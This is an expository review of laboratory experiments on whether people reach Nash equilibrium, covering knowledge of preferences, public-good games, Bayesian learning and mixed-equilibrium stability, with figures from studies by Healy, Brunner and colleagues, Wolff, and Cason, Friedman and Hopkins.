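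Healy (2024), which replaces the earlier paper, puts more weight on people's own choices. Healy measured subjects' payoffs, their beliefs about others' choices and their beliefs about others' beliefs in a wider range of games. In one of these, the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing sum. If both were known to be selfish, the first player would end it at once. Selfish subjects passed early on because they correctly believed that altruistic opponents would pass back to them. An experimenter who assumed that everybody was selfish, and that everybody knew it, would have counted their passing as a mistake.

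In the prisoner's dilemma, many subjects cooperated even though they knew it would bring them outcomes they liked less. Healy also found irrational play in two-by-two games where subjects showed no concern for the other player's payment, and attributes it to loss aversion and stubbornness. Knowing an opponent's preferences wouldn't help players reach equilibrium if they don't act on their own preferences.

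*Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* found that only just over half of subjects' choices were best responses to their stated beliefs. Allowing for concern about the other player's payment raised this share only slightly.

Asking people about their beliefs may change how they play. Healy (2017) accepted that it probably does, but noted that subjects' choices in familiar games such as the prisoner's dilemma matched those in previous studies.

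### Showing players each other's rankings

Brunner and colleagues isolated the effect of knowing an opponent's preferences by revealing them to only some subjects. In 2014, they had 164 people at the University of Heidelberg each rank eight pairs of payments, such as 8 euros for themselves and 3 for someone else, or 7 euros each. The subjects then played four two-by-two games whose outcomes came from the same list. They played each game once, against a new anonymous opponent, and learned no results until the end. Eighty subjects saw the opponent's ranking of the four outcomes beside their own, and the other 84 saw only their own.

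Weibull had worried that people would misreport their preferences to influence later opponents. Brunner and colleagues dealt with this by paying each subject for one randomly chosen decision, which had a 7/8 chance of coming from the ranking stage. If it did, the computer drew two of the eight pairs and paid whichever the subject had ranked higher. Subjects who knew that others would see their rankings didn't yet know which games they would play, so they couldn't tell which lie would help them.

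Only 55 per cent of the subjects always preferred the pair with more money for themselves. For the others, an experimenter who treated money as the payoff would have analysed the wrong game.

Most of the 656 decisions can't show whether knowing the opponent's preferences matters. A player with a dominant strategy doesn't need to know them, and some games had equilibria in which the player might use either strategy. Brunner and colleagues therefore looked at the 147 decisions in which the player had a single equilibrium strategy that wasn't dominant. In all of these, the opponent had a dominant strategy. A player who knew this and knew that the opponent was rational could predict the opponent's choice and respond to it, without the knowledge of conjectures that Aumann and Brandenburger's result generally requires.

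Brunner and colleagues estimated the effect with a logit regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of equilibrium play. The estimate was −0.88 for players without the information, and having it added 0.93, with a standard error of 0.36. Converted into probabilities, these are

1/(1 + e^0.88) ≈ 0.29 and 1/(1 + e^−0.05) ≈ 0.51.

Subjects' decisions matched equilibrium in 22 of 75 cases when they did not know each other's preferences and in 37 of 72 when they did. Among subjects who never chose a strategy dominated under their own ranking, the share rose from 24 to 56 per cent. It rose in each of the four games, but the increase was statistically significant on its own only in the third.

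That third game helps explain why the share without the information was well below what coin tossing would give. Row's payment is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 4 | 8, 3 |
| D | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |

If both players care only about their own money, Row does better with U whatever Column does, and Column's best response to U is L. But R pays Column 7 if Row does not play U, and only 1 less than L if Row does. Column therefore does better with L only if Row is more than 80 per cent likely to play U.

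Even knowing Row's preferences, Column has reason to doubt that Row will use its dominant strategy. Across the four games, subjects who had a dominant strategy failed to use it about a quarter of the time. If Row fails to use it that often here, Column earns 4.00 on average from R and 3.75 from L. So some of the players who departed from equilibrium may have been responding sensibly to opponents who made mistakes. Knowing each other's preferences meets one of the conditions for equilibrium, but the players also had to trust each other's rationality, and in this game they had good reason not to.

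Brunner and colleagues tested which features of a strategy made people choose it. When people did not know each other's preferences, whether a strategy was the equilibrium one did not significantly affect their choices. They favoured strategies that could lead to their favourite outcome (maxmax) and those that couldn't lead to their least favourite (maxmin). When they knew each other's preferences, they also favoured equilibrium strategies, but they still favoured maxmax and maxmin strategies. The published version, *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more Nash equilibrium play?* (Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau, 2021), reports that subjects were more likely to play maxmin and maxmax strategies than Nash equilibrium strategies.

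Accounts of the size of the effect differ. Wolff (2025), in *Predicting voluntary contributions by “revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium”*, cites the published version as finding that the share of choices matching equilibrium rose from 42–47 per cent to 51–52 per cent when players knew each other's rankings, and notes that random choice would give 50. The working paper reports a similar share for players who had this information, but only 29 per cent for those who didn't. That 29 per cent covers only the 147 decisions, and Wolff doesn't specify which decisions the higher figures cover. Adding the players with dominant strategies to the working paper's sample doesn't reproduce Wolff's figures, because it raises the two shares to about 60 and 67 per cent. Both versions of the study report a significant effect, but it could be as small as 4 percentage points or as large as 22. In both, players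 who knew each other's rankings matched equilibrium only about half the time.

This fits Weibull's guess that violations would be fairly common in games slightly more complex than the two-offer game, even among players who knew each other's preferences. But the samples were small, and about a third of the subjects contradicted their own stated ranking at least once. They did so equally often in both groups, which suggests that people weren't misreporting on purpose. Still, some of the rankings may not have reflected what the subjects really wanted.

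Rankings also don't show how much better one outcome is than another, so Brunner and colleagues couldn't calculate mixed equilibria. This also limited what they could conclude about Bayesian equilibrium. They assumed that subjects knew how common each ranking was and that some players chose at random. They showed that, with suitable payoff numbers, this model could account for all the choices people made when they didn't know each other's rankings. Some other patterns of choices would have refuted the model. But Ledyard's result is a reason for caution, because an analyst who can choose the payoff numbers freely can fit many patterns of choices.

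### Knowing how the others would respond

People may want to treat others as others treat them, which a ranking of payments does not capture. Wolff's experiments account for this by measuring how people respond to others instead. They use a public-good game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the players, so the group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns most by contributing nothing.

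In Wolff's *When best-replies are not in equilibrium*, each member of a group of three received 20 euros and could contribute any multiple of 4. The experimenter multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally, so contributors got back 50 cents of each euro they gave. Each subject had earlier been grouped with different partners and stated how much they would give for every combination of contributions by two others who had already moved. About 60 per cent were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others did, and 23 per cent gave little or nothing whatever the others did.

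Wolff treated these answers as best responses. An equilibrium is then a set of contributions in which each person gives what they said they would give in response to the other two. Wolff calculated the equilibria for every possible group of three among the 236 participants. In 60 per cent of the groups, the only equilibrium was for nobody to contribute. Most of the others had several equilibria, often ranging from no contributions to high ones.

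Some subjects then saw the complete response tables of both partners before choosing, some could also have the computer list the equilibria, and some saw neither. When giving nothing was the only equilibrium, 56 per cent gave nothing without the tables and about 71 per cent did with them. The list of equilibria made no further difference, although 90 per cent of those who could look at it did, so an inability to calculate the equilibrium was apparently not why people missed it.

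Subjects also guessed what their partners had contributed and could list up to four combinations. About 80 per cent of those who had seen the tables played a best response to at least one of their guesses, compared with about 36 to 52 per cent if Wolff had paired contributions and guesses at random. But roughly two thirds of them didn't have the right combination on their list. Only 6 of 60 groups were in equilibrium, and in all six nobody contributed.

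You can't tell from a table of responses what a conditional cooperator will do, because that depends on what they expect the others to give. Suppose three people each want to give 4 euros less than the other two give on average. Someone who expects the others to give 12 will give 8, and someone who expects 8 will give 4. The players reach zero only if they follow this reasoning to the end and trust the others to do the same. People who always give nothing are easier to predict. When a group had at least two of them, about 15 per cent of the subjects failed to list the right combination, compared with more than 80 per cent in groups of three conditional cooperators.

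Subjects got their own part right far more often than they correctly predicted what their partners would do. This is close to Bernheim's view that people can know each other's payoffs and act rationally without being in equilibrium, because nothing has aligned their expectations.

### How equilibrium can predict strangers' behaviour

Wolff (2025) reached a more favourable result by using responses measured in one sample to predict how often people in other samples would choose each contribution, rather than checking whether particular groups were in equilibrium.

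Wolff illustrates the method with a population of four, in which everyone can give 0, 1 or 2. Two people match whatever their partner gives, one always gives 0, and one matches gifts of 0 or 1 but never gives more than 1. Wolff pairs each type with every type, including its own, and finds the equilibria, choosing the one with the highest total earnings if there are several. For example, two people who always match their partner both give 2, but if one of them is paired with the person who always gives 0, both give 0. Wolff predicts that 43.75 per cent of choices in the whole population will be 0, 31.25 per cent 1, and 25 per cent 2.

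Wolff then predicted play in eight data sets from one-shot public-good games with two or three players. Six came from other economists' studies, and two were new. In seven of the eight, the players knew nothing about their partners' preferences. The equilibrium prediction of the share of people choosing each contribution had a root-mean-square error of about 13 percentage points. The error was about 30 points if Wolff assumed that everyone was selfish. It was 22 and 18 points for two models, by Fehr and Schmidt and by Arifovic and Ledyard, in which people dislike unequal payments or care about the group's earnings. The equilibrium prediction was the best of the four in every two-player data set, and about as good as the Arifovic–Ledyard model with three players.

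This is surprising because the players lacked the knowledge that is supposed to lead to equilibrium. But Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient for equilibrium, not necessary, so people may reach it another way. A match between the predicted and actual shares is also a much weaker finding than equilibrium in each pair. In Wolff's population of four, suppose that the people who match their partners don't know whom they will meet, and that half the time they expect a gift of 2, a quarter of the time a gift of 1, and a quarter of the time nothing. They will then choose 0, 1 and 2 exactly as often as the equilibrium calculation predicts, even though many of them will guess wrong about their own partner. They don't need to know anyone's preferences if their expectations are roughly right on average.

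Two of Wolff's findings support this reading. In the new experiment without information, 72 people played with strangers and reported what they expected others to do. Wolff split them by how definite their expectations were, and the prediction was off by about 16 points for the half with vague expectations and about 7 points for the half with definite ones. In the one data set where players saw their partner's responses in advance, the error for the 70 people tested was only 4 to 5 points. Wolff notes that the error was this small partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

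Wolff therefore also predicted the choice of each of the 152 people in that last experiment. Each of them had given their responses three times and had seen their actual partner's first set. With six possible contributions, a random guess would be right one time in six. The equilibrium prediction was exactly right for 51 per cent of people, and the assumption that everyone is selfish was right for 41 per cent.

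Wolff grouped the subjects by whether their own responses had stayed about the same across the three occasions and whether they expected other people's responses to stay about the same. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the equilibrium prediction exactly.

| | Expected others' responses to change | Expected others' responses to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Own responses changed | 36 | 53 |
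| Own responses stayed the same | 45 | 65 |

So equilibrium predicted best for people who took the preferences they saw at face value, and those people also acted on their expectations more often. Among subjects who passed both tests, 78 per cent chose roughly a best response to what they expected others to do, compared with 43 per cent of those who passed neither. Wolff suggests that some people feel they understand a situation, expect others to behave predictably in it, and so trust their expectations enough to act on them.

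This doesn't show that confidence causes equilibrium play, because Wolff sorted people by their beliefs instead of assigning those beliefs. People who think carefully might both expect others to be consistent and choose consistently themselves. Wolff thinks the difference is between people, not situations. Only 66 of the 152 gave stable responses by Wolff's criterion, so for most people a single measurement is an unreliable guide to what they want.

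Knowing the partner's responses was also not always enough to work out which equilibrium to aim for, because about a third of the pairs had more than one. In these pairs, 36 per cent of people chose the contribution from the equilibrium with the highest total earnings, 26 per cent chose one from a less generous equilibrium, and 36 per cent chose one that was not part of any equilibrium. Wolff argues that many public-good problems might be solved if people could agree beforehand on how to choose between equilibria.

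Wolff's results differ from those of Brunner and colleagues partly because the two studies measured different things. The rankings in Brunner and colleagues' study covered only payments, whereas the responses Wolff collected also reflect a wish to return a favour. In Brunner and colleagues' two-by-two games, a choice could only match equilibrium or not, whether by chance or by design, while Wolff could see how far off people were. Many of Wolff's subjects also had an easy choice, because someone who gives nothing whatever the partner does is in equilibrium without knowing anything about the partner.

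### Learning the equilibrium without learning the payoffs

In all these experiments, people played each game once or without learning the results, so they couldn't learn from experience as Kalai and Lehrer's players do. Cox, Shachat and Walker, in *An Experiment to Evaluate Bayesian Learning of Nash Equilibrium Play*, tested learning directly by having subjects with private payoffs play repeatedly. They built an example in which Jordan's model of Bayesian learning predicts a definite choice in nearly every period.

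When the subjects' actual payoffs gave the game a single pure-strategy equilibrium, play converged to it, as Jordan's theory predicts. This happened even when the subjects hadn't gained complete information about each other. When the game had two pure-strategy equilibria, the theory's predictions didn't match how the subjects played.

The successful case is also the easier one in theory, because to settle at a pure equilibrium, a player only has to learn which action the opponent will take, and a wide range of payoffs can lead the opponent to the same action. In the matching game, by contrast, the probability with which B should show Heads changes whenever a does. The success of Cox and colleagues' subjects is therefore good evidence that people can reach equilibrium without learning each other's preferences, but only in games where the details of those preferences don't matter much. The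 failure with two equilibria resembles what Wolff found in public-good games, where people also had trouble settling on the same one of several equilibria.

### Mixed equilibria that learning should and should not reach

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, studied games whose only equilibrium is mixed. They tested whether people's adjustments lead towards the equilibrium in some games and away from it in others. The theorems on learning depend on this whether or not payoffs are hidden. The experiments don't test the effect of hidden payoffs, because all the subjects had the same payment table.

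The experiment used rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, called Dumb because it is never the best response to any single move. Dumb earns 90 points against the other three moves and nothing against itself, while the others earn 20 against it. Among the original three moves, a win earns 150 points, a tie 60 and a loss nothing in one version of the game, and 120, 90 and nothing in the other. In both versions, the only equilibrium is to play Dumb half the time and each of the other moves a sixth of the time, which gives each player an expected 45 points.

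Whether learning should lead players to equilibrium depends on the prizes for winning and tying. In the second version, a loss gives 90 points less than a tie, and a win gives only 30 more. Players who respond to recent play should then move away from equilibrium into a cycle of rock, paper and scissors like Shapley's, and stop playing Dumb altogether. In the first version, the same players should approach the equilibrium. Learning theory therefore predicts very different shares of Dumb in the two games, while Nash equilibrium predicts the same share in both.

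Groups of 12 subjects, 144 in all, played one version for 80 rounds, with a new random opponent each time. After each round, they saw their opponent's move and how often the whole group had chosen each move. For half the groups, the points were worth two and a half times as much money. The table shows how often subjects chose each move, in per cent.

| Game and stakes | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Dumb |
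|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50 |
| Cycle that learning predicts in the unstable game | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Unstable game, high stakes | 22.6 | 23.1 | 28.0 | 26.3 |
| Unstable game, low stakes | 22.1 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 36.8 |
| Stable game, high stakes | 17.6 | 23.3 | 21.2 | 37.8 |
| Stable game, low stakes | 17.2 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 42.0 |

Subjects played Dumb least in the unstable game with high stakes, as the theory of learning predicts. Cason and colleagues estimated that the long-run share of Dumb was about 22 per cent for that group and about 45 per cent for the stable game with low stakes. The second estimate was the only one of the four that they couldn't statistically distinguish from the equilibrium share of 50 per cent. Quantal response equilibrium predicts that higher stakes bring play closer to Nash equilibrium in both games, but subjects were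 further from it when the stakes were high.

The theory of learning predicted the direction correctly but not the amounts. Dumb never came close to disappearing, and its share tended to rise over the 80 rounds even in the unstable game. The theory also predicts that higher stakes bring play closer to equilibrium in the stable game, but if anything they moved it further away.

When Cason and colleagues fitted a general learning model to the choices, they found that subjects responded too weakly to differences in payoffs for the model to predict any cycle. They also found that subjects reacted to the payoffs they received and hardly at all to those they could have had from other moves. This puzzled them, because the subjects could see the payment table and knew what the opponent had done. Fictitious play and regret matching both require players to work out what other moves would have earned,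 so these subjects seem closer to Young's trial-and-error players, who go only by the payoffs they get. If people often ignore information about their own payoffs, hiding their opponents' payoffs from them may matter less than the theory suggests.

### Average play and the play of each round

Other experiments have found cycles of this kind without a clear effect on average play. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, pairs of subjects repeatedly played one of two games with three moves each. The equilibrium was stable under learning in one game and unstable in the other. Average play was close to equilibrium in both games, even though choices cycled strongly.

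A revised version of *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2010) lists further examples. In 1990, James Brown and Robert Rosenthal re-examined an experiment by Barry O'Neill and found that the subjects' moves matched the equilibrium frequencies overall but depended on previous moves, whereas equilibrium requires each move to be random and independent of earlier ones. In experiments on firms that compete on price, average prices came close to the equilibrium frequencies, but prices kept cycling.

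These results resemble the averages in the theorems on regret and fictitious play, which can settle while the players do not.

Most subjects in these studies were students who had an hour or two to learn an artificial game, and people with more practice may do better. Cason and colleagues cite studies of professional tennis and football players whose choices in matches fit a mixed equilibrium. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij also found that professional athletes could play a mixed equilibrium in the laboratory. But Steven Levitt and colleagues found in further experiments that professionals did no better than students.
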